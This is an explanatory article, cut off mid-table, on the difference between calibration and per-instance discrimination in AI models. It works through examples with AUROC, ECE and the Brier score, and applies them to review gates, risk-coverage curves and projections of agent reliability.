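# Knowing which outputs are wrong: per-instance discrimination and average accuracy in AI models

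## What is the difference between being right on average and knowing which answers are wrong?

Accuracy is the share of a model's outputs that are correct, and most benchmarks report it as their headline figure. A model with 90% accuracy on a set of questions gets nine in ten of them right, but the figure doesn't show which nine. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones case by case. Someone who has to act on one particular answer, or who has time to re-check fifty answers out of a thousand, needs discrimination, because accuracy gives only the odds that a randomly chosen answer is correct.

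A model can be highly accurate and still have no discrimination, meaning no ability to tell its correct outputs from its wrong ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. Measuring the difference requires a signal that varies from output to output. This is usually confidence, a number giving the chance that a particular output is correct.

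Confidence can be good or bad in two ways, and a lot of confusion comes from running them together. Calibration is agreement between confidence and success rate over many outputs. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 each, of which 80 should turn out right. Formally, a model has perfect calibration if

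$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Discrimination here is how well a model's confidence figures separate its correct outputs from its incorrect ones. To discriminate well, the figures have to be higher for correct outputs than for incorrect ones, but they don't have to match any success rate.

### Two models with 90 right answers each

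Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 90 right. Model A gives 90% confidence to every answer. Model B gives 100% confidence to 80 answers, all of which are right, and 50% confidence to the other 20, of which 10 are right.

Both models are perfectly calibrated. Model A gives every answer 90% confidence, and 90% of its answers are right. Model B is right every time when its confidence is 100% and half the time when its confidence is 50%. Someone re-checking 20 of B's answers can find all ten of its errors by choosing the 20 with 50% confidence. Any 20 of A's answers will contain two errors on average.

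Model A's calibration is easy to achieve, because anyone can work out a model's overall accuracy and attach that figure to every output. Meteorologists noticed this long ago. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) remarks that calibrated forecasts are not hard to produce if they don't have to be informative. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point about language models in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, using the example of a constant confidence of 0.6 on answers that are right 60% of the time.

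A model described as "well calibrated" doesn't necessarily have confidence that can pick out its mistakes, though even specialists confuse the two properties. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reasonably argue that developers should publish more than accuracy. They open with almost the same example as the one above, in which two models are right 90% of the time but only one has confidence that makes its errors stand out, and they attribute the difference to calibration. But Model A is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't distinguish its ten errors from its 90 right answers. Their own formal definition allows for this, since a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time counts as perfectly calibrated.

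### Counting pairs

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The meaning is simpler than the name. Pick one correct answer and one incorrect answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{(\text{pairs where the correct answer has higher confidence}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{tied pairs})}{(\text{number correct}) \times (\text{number incorrect})}$$

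Random guessing would give a value of 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one. Below 0.5, confidence tends to be higher on the wrong answers.

Each model has 90 correct and 10 incorrect answers, which makes 900 pairs. For Model A, all 900 are ties, so its AUROC is 450/900 = 0.5. For Model B, the 80 correct answers at 100% score higher than all 10 incorrect ones, which adds 800. The 10 correct answers at 50% tie with the 10 incorrect ones, and those 100 ties add 50. Model B's AUROC is therefore (800 + 50)/900 = 0.944, which is above the usual range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues, reviewing published results, give for realistic factual questions.

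The same counting works for people. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) used one reader's ratings of 109 CT images, on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 58 normal and 51 abnormal images formed 2,958 pairs, and the reader's ratings scored 2,642 points on them. Dividing points by pairs gives 0.893, the chance that this reader rated a random abnormal image as more suspicious than a random normal one.

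Ties are common because language models often output the same few high confidence figures, so the rule for ties affects the score. The formula printed by Rabanser and colleagues counts only outright wins. Taken literally, it would give Model A an AUROC of 0 and Model B 0.889. Princeton's *Methodology*, on the project's website, gives ties half credit, so a constant confidence gets 0.5, as it should.

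Halving all of Model B's confidences ruins its calibration but doesn't change its ranking. The 80 answers that were at 100% drop to 50%, although all of them are right, and the other 20 drop to 25%, although half of them are right. The AUROC is still 0.944, because halving two confidences never changes which is larger. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports this combination of strong discrimination and high calibration error in several open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families.

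The two defects differ in how easily one can repair them. Given a stock of past answers with known outcomes, an engineer can see that the halved model's 50% answers are always right and its 25% answers are right half the time, relabel them 100% and 50%, and have Model B back. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, describes this form of recalibration, which replaces each forecast value with the success rate observed at that value. For Model A the same recipe replaces 90% with 90%. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, state the general rule: statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration, and it cannot improve a forecast's power to separate one situation from another. (The repair does assume that future cases resemble the past ones, which is not guaranteed.)

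This asymmetry is a good reason to worry more about discrimination than about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, however, consider AUROC less interpretable and less useful for deployment, because it ignores whether stated probabilities match actual error rates. Their objection holds when someone has to take a figure at face value, for instance to decide whether a 5% chance of error justifies a check. But a team with labelled data can usually calibrate the probabilities afterwards.

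### Flags, rates and the curve behind the name

People often turn a confidence score into a yes-or-no decision by flagging every answer below some threshold and accepting the rest. The flag's true positive rate is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of right answers it flags. The flag discriminates between wrong and right answers only if its true positive rate is higher than its false positive rate.

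With the threshold at 75%, Model B's flag marks all 10 wrong answers (a true positive rate of 100%) and 10 of the 90 right ones (a false positive rate of 11%). A policy of accepting everything flags nothing, so both its rates are 0% and it has no discrimination. It still classifies 90% of the answers correctly, because 90 of the 100 it accepts are right. Model B's flag also classifies 90% correctly, since it is right about the 80 answers it accepts and the 10 errors it flags. The two policies therefore have the same accuracy, even though only Model B's flag finds any of the errors. *The augmentation-automation boundary is discrimination not accuracy*, an online note, gives the same example but treats acceptance as the "positive" outcome, so both rates for "accept everything" are 100%. The conclusion is the same under either convention.

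The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. Model B's curve starts at (0, 0), where nothing is flagged, rises to (0.11, 1), and then runs along the top to (1, 1), where everything is flagged. The area under it is 0.944, the same as the result from counting pairs. Model A allows only two policies, flagging nothing or flagging everything, and the line between them is the diagonal, which has an area of 0.5 under it.

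Since AUROC sums up the whole curve, it can hide where the trouble lies. Change Model B in either of two ways:

- Raise one of its wrong answers from 50% to 100%.
- Lower nine of its right answers from 100% to 50%.

Both changes lower the AUROC to 805/900, or 0.894. For many uses, the first is far worse because it creates a confident error, a wrong output with high confidence. No threshold can flag that error without also flagging every right answer at 100% confidence. The second change makes somebody do nine needless checks.

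AUROC also gets harder to estimate as models improve, because there are fewer wrong answers to compare with the right ones. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) measured it for 33 models in six groups of subjects, with up to 250 questions in each group. A model typically made only 20 errors in a group, and the 95% interval around its AUROC was about 0.20 wide. A difference of a few hundredths in AUROC between two accurate models may well be noise.

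### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Two other scores appear throughout this literature, and it is easy to mistake either for a measure of discrimination.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts outputs into bins by confidence, often ten of them. For each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy, and then it averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs:

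$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of outputs in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of outputs. The best value is zero, which Models A and B both have. The halved version of Model B has an ECE of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45, which is very bad. ECE does not measure discrimination at all, nor should it, because it is a measure of calibration.

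Expected calibration error (ECE) is not a fully dependable measure of calibration. Suppose half of a model's answers carry 81% confidence and are right 89% of the time, while the other half carry 89% confidence and are right 81% of the time. All the answers fall into the 80% to 90% confidence bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 85%. The ECE is therefore zero, even though both confidence levels are off by 8 percentage points and the more confident answers are right less often. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that binning can miss some forms of miscalibration and that the result depends heavily on the number of bins. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), ECE also falls as the number of data points grows, even when the model's calibration is unchanged.

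The Brier score goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In the form now usual for right-or-wrong outcomes, it is the average squared gap between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Each of Model A's right answers contributes 0.01 and each wrong one contributes 0.81, for an average of 0.09. Model B's 80 certain answers contribute 0 and its other 20 contribute 0.25 each, for an average of 0.05. Unlike ECE, the Brier score separates A from B.

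It does so because it mixes several things. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts, and Siegert gives a short derivation:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(a_k - c_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

In this formula, $c_k$ is one of the model's confidence levels, $n_k$ is the number of outputs at that level, $a_k$ is their accuracy, and $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy. Reliability is calibration error, so smaller is better. Resolution measures how far accuracy at the different confidence levels spreads out from the overall accuracy, so it is closely related to discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.09 for any model that is right 90% of the time.

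| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Model B | 90% | 0 | 0.944 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Model B, confidences halved | 90% | 0.45 | 0.944 | 0.2125 | 0.04 | 0.2625 |

The halved version of Model B has a Brier score nearly three times as bad as Model A's, although its confidence is much better at picking out errors. The uncertainty term can also mislead. A model that is right 99% of the time and gives every answer 99% confidence has a Brier score of about 0.01. That is about a fifth of Model B's score, and lower is better, yet the model's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. This matters when comparing newer and older models. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score, flipped so that 1 is best, as their overall measure of how predictable an agent is, and list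 calibration and AUROC separately. Model A gets 0.91 on the flipped scale. Because a rise in this score can come from accuracy alone, the separate AUROC figures are better evidence of whether a model has improved at picking out its errors.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) shows that these scores can disagree on real data. It compares the confidence that small Qwen2.5 models stated with the agreement among their repeated answers, using 842 test questions. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but only half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Its ECE was low because the stated figures, once converted into probabilities, clustered near the overall success rate of 28%, as in the Model A example.

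### Where the confidence figure comes from

A language model has no single built-in confidence figure for an answer. Researchers get one in four main ways:

- They ask for it. This is stated confidence, a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly confident" in the model's own output.
- They compute it from token probabilities. A model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) as it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer, usually with a correction for length.
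- They put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness, and measure how far the answers agree. Better versions group the answers by meaning, so that a change of wording doesn't count as disagreement.
- They train a separate predictor on examples with known outcomes. Often it is a "probe", a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as its input.

These figures are not interchangeable, and even one of them can change with how it is measured. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. If all three reflected one underlying quantity, they should have ranked the questions similarly, but the rank correlations between them ran from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On questions where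 the models had stated a confidence of 90 or more, they still passed 27% of the time when given the option.

An AUROC therefore describes a model together with a way of measuring its confidence and a particular set of questions. The differences between confidence signals are also a practical reason to compare them by AUROC rather than ECE. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and because agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values.

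### Origins of the distinction

Several fields drew this distinction before it was applied to language models. Radar engineers developed the receiver operating characteristic curve during the Second World War to judge how well operators could detect enemy objects, and psychologists then used it to study perception. By the time of Hanley and McNeil, radiologists were using it to compare imaging systems. In weather forecasting, Brier pointed out in 1950 that a forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best to repeat the long-run frequency of rain every time, which is Model A's policy. He added that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is "not sufficient" to show how useful the forecasts are. Psychologists who study how well people judge their own knowledge drew a similar distinction, and Yona and colleagues note that some have argued that resolution is the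 better guide to a person's self-knowledge. Cacioli explains that the usual measure in that research is the "Type-2 AUROC", which applies the same pair counting to a person's confidence in right and wrong answers. Computer scientists came to the problem through classifiers with a reject option, which may decline to classify a case, as in Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener's 2010 work on selective prediction. Declining low-confidence cases reduces such a program's error rate on the rest only if its confidence tends to be lower on the cases it would get wrong.

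## How does discrimination affect what can be done without human review?

In augmentation, a person reviews AI output before it takes effect, as a programmer does with a coding assistant's suggestions. In automation, the output takes effect without review, as when a customer-service chatbot issues a refund. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton argue that an agent has to be more reliable the more it does on its own. A reviewer can catch mistakes, which in their view explains why coding assistants spread so widely while still making plenty of them. An agent that gets 90% of its tasks right but fails unpredictably on the others may be, in their words, "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system". On their public dashboard of results, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, they call reliability a hard prerequisite for automation.

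In the Princeton work, "unpredictably" covers several kinds of failure. An agent might succeed at a task on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday, stumble when a user rephrases a request, or report the same confidence whether it is right or wrong. The online note *The augmentation-automation boundary is discrimination not accuracy* gives the sharpest version of the thesis, focusing only on the last of these. It argues that augmentation needs only decent average accuracy, because the human reviewer supplies the discrimination, meaning the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones. Automation needs another source of discrimination, either the model's own confidence or a verifier (anything outside the model's confidence that judges an output, such as a test suite). The note adds that larger models reliably gain accuracy but do not reliably gain discrimination, so scaling alone cannot move a system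 from augmentation to automation. That premise rests on Princeton's measurements of 14 models, and the note leaves open whether discrimination improves with size within a single model family.

An agent with modest average accuracy could in principle do some tasks without human review. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent gets the mixed tasks right half the time, its overall accuracy is 50%. But a signal that showed only which of these three groups a task belonged to would have an AUROC of 0.94, and an operator could hand over a third of the tasks with no review. It is uncertain whether anyone can get such a signal,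 since an agent can fail consistently on a task without the failure being easy to recognise.

### When a check is worth its price

A gate is a rule that lets outputs above some confidence threshold through and sends the rest to review. The right threshold depends on costs. Let $p$ be the calibrated confidence in one output, $L$ the cost of an error that nobody catches, and $r$ the cost of a review. Letting the output through costs nothing if it is right and $L$ if it is wrong, so the expected cost is $(1-p)L$. Reviewing it costs $r$ either way, assuming for now that the reviewer finds and fixes every error at no extra cost. The cheaper policy is therefore to let an output through when

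$$(1-p)\,L < r, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{r}{L}.$$

If a review costs \$5 and an uncaught error costs \$500, only outputs with more than 99% confidence should skip review. If the error costs \$20, the threshold drops to 75%. This is a form of Chow's rule (1957), which *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes as the optimal way to decide when a classifier should withhold its prediction.

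The threshold for skipping review is lower when reviewers miss errors. If a reviewer catches a share $s$ of the errors, a review prevents an expected loss of only $(1-p)sL$, so the output should go out unreviewed when that is less than $r$. With the \$5 review, the \$500 error and a reviewer who catches half the errors, the threshold falls from 99% to 98%. Fewer outputs are then worth reviewing, though more errors get out.

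The two models from the earlier example show how much discrimination is worth at different stakes. Model A's confidence is always 90%, while Model B's is 100% on 80 right answers and 50% on the other 20, half of them wrong. Measure all costs in reviews:

| Cost of an uncaught error | Model A: cheapest policy | Model B: cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 reviews | let all 100 through, total cost 15 | let all 100 through, total cost 15 |
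| 5 reviews | let all 100 through, total cost 50 | review 20, total cost 20 |
| 50 reviews | review all 100, total cost 100 | review 20, total cost 20 |

The rule gives the same verdict on every answer from Model A, so the whole batch goes to a reviewer if the loss from one error exceeds that of ten reviews, and otherwise the whole batch goes through. With Model B, the total loss never exceeds that of 20 reviews. Model B has no advantage only when the loss from one error is less than that of two reviews, because then even an answer with a 50% chance of being wrong isn't worth checking.

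### The risk-coverage curve

Many organisations can't put a price on an error but can say what error rate they would accept. They need to know how many outputs a gate can let through without exceeding that rate. The share of outputs a gate lets through is its coverage, and the error rate among those outputs is its selective risk. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) interprets selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, such as the chance that a hospital's classifier is wrong about a patient when the gate has accepted its prediction.

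The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) constructs it by ranking all $n$ outputs from most to least confident. For the top $i$ outputs, coverage is $i/n$ and risk is the share of those $i$ that are wrong. Calculating both for every $i$ gives the points on the curve.

Model A's curve is flat because about 10% of the accepted answers are wrong at any coverage. Model B's risk is zero up to 80% coverage and then rises. At 90% coverage, the gate has accepted ten answers that each have a 50% chance of being correct. On average, five of the 90 accepted answers are wrong, for a risk of 5.6%. Both curves end at 10% because the risk at full coverage is the model's overall error rate.

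*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) turns the curve into a design method. The engineer sets a maximum risk, uses a labelled sample to find gates that should stay under it with high probability, and picks the gate with the greatest coverage.

Even with a perfect ranking, a model's average accuracy limits how many outputs can be accepted without review. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real gates with an ideal one that accepts every correct output before any incorrect one. For a model with accuracy $a$, the ideal gate makes no errors up to coverage $a$. Beyond that, accuracy among the accepted outputs is $a/c$ at coverage $c$. If at most 1% of accepted outputs may be wrong, a model with 90% accuracy can therefore reach a coverage of at most 0.90/0.99, or about 91%. Bad ranking is one reason real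 gates fall short of the ideal. Others include outcomes that are too noisy for anyone to predict and errors in thresholds set on small samples.

### How much coverage a given AUROC buys

To get from AUROC to coverage, one has to assume something about the shape of the confidence scores. A standard choice is that the scores of correct outputs and the scores of incorrect outputs both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Let $d$ be the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. Then

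$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

A threshold $t$ standard deviations above the average incorrect score lets through a share $\Phi(d-t)$ of the correct outputs and $\Phi(-t)$ of the incorrect ones. For a model with accuracy $a$, this gives

$$\text{coverage} = a\,\Phi(d-t) + (1-a)\,\Phi(-t), \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{(1-a)\,\Phi(-t)}{\text{coverage}}.$$

Setting the risk to 1% and solving for $t$ gives the greatest coverage that keeps errors among the outputs let through to one in a hundred:

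| AUROC | 90% accuracy | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.6 | about 0% | about 0% | 9% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 21% | 71% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 40% | 83% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 52% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 74% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

In the column for 90% accuracy, a gate with an AUROC of 0.75 lets through about 42 of every thousand outputs, and people check the other 958. With an AUROC of 0.9, more than half go through. Yona and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 for realistic factual questions, which correspond to coverage between 0.5% and 32%. Seemingly small differences in AUROC can therefore determine whether a gate is worth building.

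Weak discrimination is more useful when the task can tolerate more errors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest letting an agent act alone on the half of its outputs with the highest confidence and sending the other half to people. Under the same assumptions and with 90% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.75 lowers the error rate in the unreviewed half from 10% to 3.9%, which might be fine for sorting incoming email. An AUROC of 0.9 lowers it to 0.9%.

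The normal curves are an assumption, and a fairly kind one, because they leave very few errors at the top of the confidence scale. AUROC on its own does not fix the risk-coverage curve, and Rabanser and Papernot point out that ranking models by AUROC can favour one with worse accuracy among the outputs it accepts. The two altered versions of Model B, which share an AUROC of 0.894, allow very different coverage:

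- With one wrong answer at 100% confidence, the top group has an error rate of 1 in 81, or 1.2%. That is over the limit, so the gate can let nothing through.
- With nine more right answers at 50% confidence, the top group still has no errors, so coverage is 71%.

The normal model would predict about 50% coverage for both. A team that wants to run a gate should plot the curve on its own data and examine the high-confidence end closely.

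A limit on the average error rate also lets through some outputs whose individual chance of error is above that limit. At 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.9, a 1% limit on average error lets through outputs with up to a 2.9% chance of being wrong. The cost rule gives the same threshold if an uncaught error costs as much as about 34 reviews. If an error costs as much as 100 reviews, the 1% limit lets too many outputs through without review.

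### Accuracy as a substitute for discrimination

Raising accuracy above the 90% assumed so far also increases coverage, even if AUROC stays at a mediocre 0.75. In the table, coverage at that AUROC is 4% at 90% accuracy, 21% at 95% and 71% at 98%. At 99% accuracy it is 100%, because the average output already meets the limit and no gate is needed. With accuracy still at 90%, AUROC would have to rise from 0.75 to about 0.945 to reach 71% coverage.

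The contrast is starkest in the row for an AUROC of 0.5, where a model with no discrimination can handle no cases without review at 98% accuracy but all of them at 99%. This is a counterexample to the claim that accuracy doesn't determine how much can be done without review. Discrimination determines that amount only while the model's average error rate is higher than the task can tolerate. Once the error rate is below that limit, every case can go unreviewed, though discrimination can still help remove many of the remaining errors with a few well-chosen checks.

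Holding AUROC fixed while accuracy rises may be unrealistic, because the errors that remain in a better model could well be the subtle ones that are hardest to flag. But if AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.65 as accuracy goes from 90% to 98%, coverage still rises from 4% to 33%. In this range, the gain from making fewer errors outweighs a substantial loss of discrimination.

The result is much more sensitive to the tolerated error rate. For the model with 98% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.75, lowering that rate from 1% to 0.1% cuts coverage from 71% to under 1%. The model is then in much the same position as the model with 90% accuracy at a tolerated error rate of 1%, and better discrimination would again be very valuable.

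A model whose failures are unpredictable can still work without human review if its error rate is within the task's tolerance, which for plenty of work is well above zero. Rabanser and colleagues concede too little when they say that sufficiently capable models will be reliable only "in the limit of perfect accuracy", where there are no failures to predict, and that current models are far from it. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give a more useful answer in *New Paper*, an essay about the study. They put the accuracy needed for autonomous work in high-stakes settings at "3-5 'nines'", or 99.9% to 99.999%, and accept that unpredictable failures would stop being an issue above that level.

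Under the cost rule, whether this bar suits a kind of work depends on how much an uncaught error costs relative to a review. If nobody can tell which outputs are likely to be wrong, dropping review makes sense at 99.9% accuracy when an error costs less than 1,000 times as much as a review, and at 99.999% when it costs less than 100,000 times as much. Those ratios fit an agent that runs an industrial plant, one of the essay's own examples, but not most office work. Where an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the break-even point is 95% accuracy, even without any discrimination.

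### How hard is each further nine?

Whether accuracy will replace discrimination depends on how quickly error rates fall. Engineers count in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each added nine cuts failures tenfold. Rabanser and colleagues expect each nine to be about as hard to add as the one before, and don't think agents built on language models are on track for the three to five nines they have in mind. Their expectation is about their composite reliability score, which deliberately excludes accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to plain failure rates.

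Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, said much the same in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called progress in self-driving a "march of nines", in which a demo that works 90% of the time is only the first nine and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He estimated that his five years at Tesla covered two or three nines. He limited the argument to work where failure has serious consequences, which he said may not be the case for many tasks and jobs.

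Progress can still be fast even if each nine of reliability is as hard to add as the last. If each tenfold cut in failures takes the same effort and effort stays constant over time, failures fall exponentially, at a rate set by how long each nine takes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a way to estimate this. He proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. If $T_{50}$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

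$$p = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/T_{50}}.$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 90% chance on a one-hour task has an 81% chance on a two-hour one. Raising the agent's success rate from 90% to 99% on tasks of the same length requires $T_{50}$ to grow about 10.5-fold, or 3.4 doublings. When Ord wrote, METR's data showed $T_{50}$ doubling every seven months. At that rate, each additional nine takes about two years, which happens to match Karpathy's two or three nines in five years.

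More recent data suggest a faster pace. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a re-estimate on a larger set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days. Combined with Ord's model, this gives the following times for an agent that now succeeds 90% of the time on tasks of some fixed length:

| Target success rate | Doublings of $T_{50}$ | At 7 months per doubling | At 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
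| 98% | 2.4 | 17 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 3.4 | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 99.9% | 6.7 | 3.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 99.999% | 13.4 | 7.8 years | 4.8 years |

The 98% row can be compared with the coverage table, where the improvement to 98% raised coverage from 4% to 71% in the example with an AUROC of 0.75. If the trend holds, that improvement would take between ten and seventeen months, even without any progress on discrimination. A critic of the Princeton view could accept that each nine is equally hard and still conclude that three nines are only a few years away.

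These figures are rough extrapolations. METR measures success rates of 50% and 80%, and nobody has measured whether the trend extends to 99%. Under Ord's model, the task length for 80% success should be 0.32 of the length for 50%, while METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25. That difference is within the noise, but Ord says it is unknown whether the model applies to other kinds of task.

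A more serious problem comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks which take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks which take them thirty, and that difficulty climbs again beyond thirty minutes. Difficulty therefore rises much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This undermines any fixed rule for how much shorter tasks must be to add another nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%. If the failure rate per minute were constant, AI would fail a three-minute task about a tenth as often as a thirty-minute one, but Fithian's curve suggests that the difference is much smaller.

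High accuracy also takes many test outputs to establish. A model with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of producing 300 outputs without a mistake, so a team needs roughly 300 correct outputs in a row to be 95% confident that accuracy is at least 99%. For 99.9% the number is 3,000, and for 99.999% it is 300,000. METR does not report task lengths at 99% success, partly because this would require many more tasks, and adds that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It still expects the trend at high success rates to resemble the one at 50% and 80%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

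Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several ways they could be wrong. They say that their choice of metrics involves judgement, and that someone might reasonably tolerate a 1% error rate even if the errors are completely unpredictable. Reliability could also be improving quickly in absolute terms while lagging behind accuracy. If their own trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, to be as hard to achieve as the last, a prediction their measurements can't settle.

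*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead criticizes the standard itself, arguing that AI should be compared with what people actually achieve, since people also become less reliable as tasks get longer and may never meet a fixed standard either. By Ord's reading of the data, the people in METR's tests succeeded on about half of the tasks at 1.5 hours and a little over 20% at 12 hours. Companies let employees do long tasks without checking every step, so they may already accept less than three to five nines of reliability. But success rates don't show what happens after a failure. An employee who gets stuck can often tell, and can ask for help before the work goes out. An AI that matches a person's success rate can therefore replace that person without review only if it is about as good at noticing when it has failed.

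## Why is it hard for a model to recognise its own mistakes?

Estimating a model's average accuracy takes surprisingly little work. If 360 of 400 graded outputs are right, the estimate is 90%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{400}} = 0.015,$$

or 1.5 percentage points. Grading 1,600 outputs would halve that. But judging the next output takes information about that particular output, and a larger sample of graded ones doesn't supply it.

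Sorting outputs into groups helps up to a point. With 20 kinds of task and 20 graded outputs of each kind, an engineer can estimate each kind's success rate with a standard error of about 7 points. Narrower groups match an individual output more closely but contain fewer graded examples, and there are none when the group is only the new output itself.

Giving a right answer and judging an answer both take information about the particular question, so the need for that information doesn't show that judging is harder. A model needs to have learned something about Peru both to name its capital and to judge whether the name is right. Its ability to recognise its own mistakes depends on whether the information it used to produce an answer is also enough to show when that answer is wrong.

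### Close calls and confident errors

A model usually gives the answer that its evidence favours, meaning the question plus whatever the model has learned. Sampling adds some randomness, but answers with far less support than the alternatives rarely come out. Most of the wrong answers that a user sees therefore had more support than the right one. Some are close calls, in which no answer had much more support than the others, and confidence based on the same evidence can flag these. The rest are confident errors, in which the evidence strongly favoured a wrong answer, so confidence based on it will be high.

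Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example close to each type. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each answer looks definite on its own, but the disagreement shows that the model was guessing. They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials the model answered 2 or 3 and never the correct answer, 1, so repeating the question would not have exposed the error nearly as well. The model probably miscounts because it receives the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells the word out before answering, gets the count right.

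A larger experiment gives a rough idea of how common the two types are. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark to four models. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer stood, and otherwise the model abstained. The paper reports accuracy and also accuracy minus the error rate, from which one can work out how many errors the check caught:

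| Model | Error rate before the check | Error rate after | Share of errors caught | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 68% | 27% |
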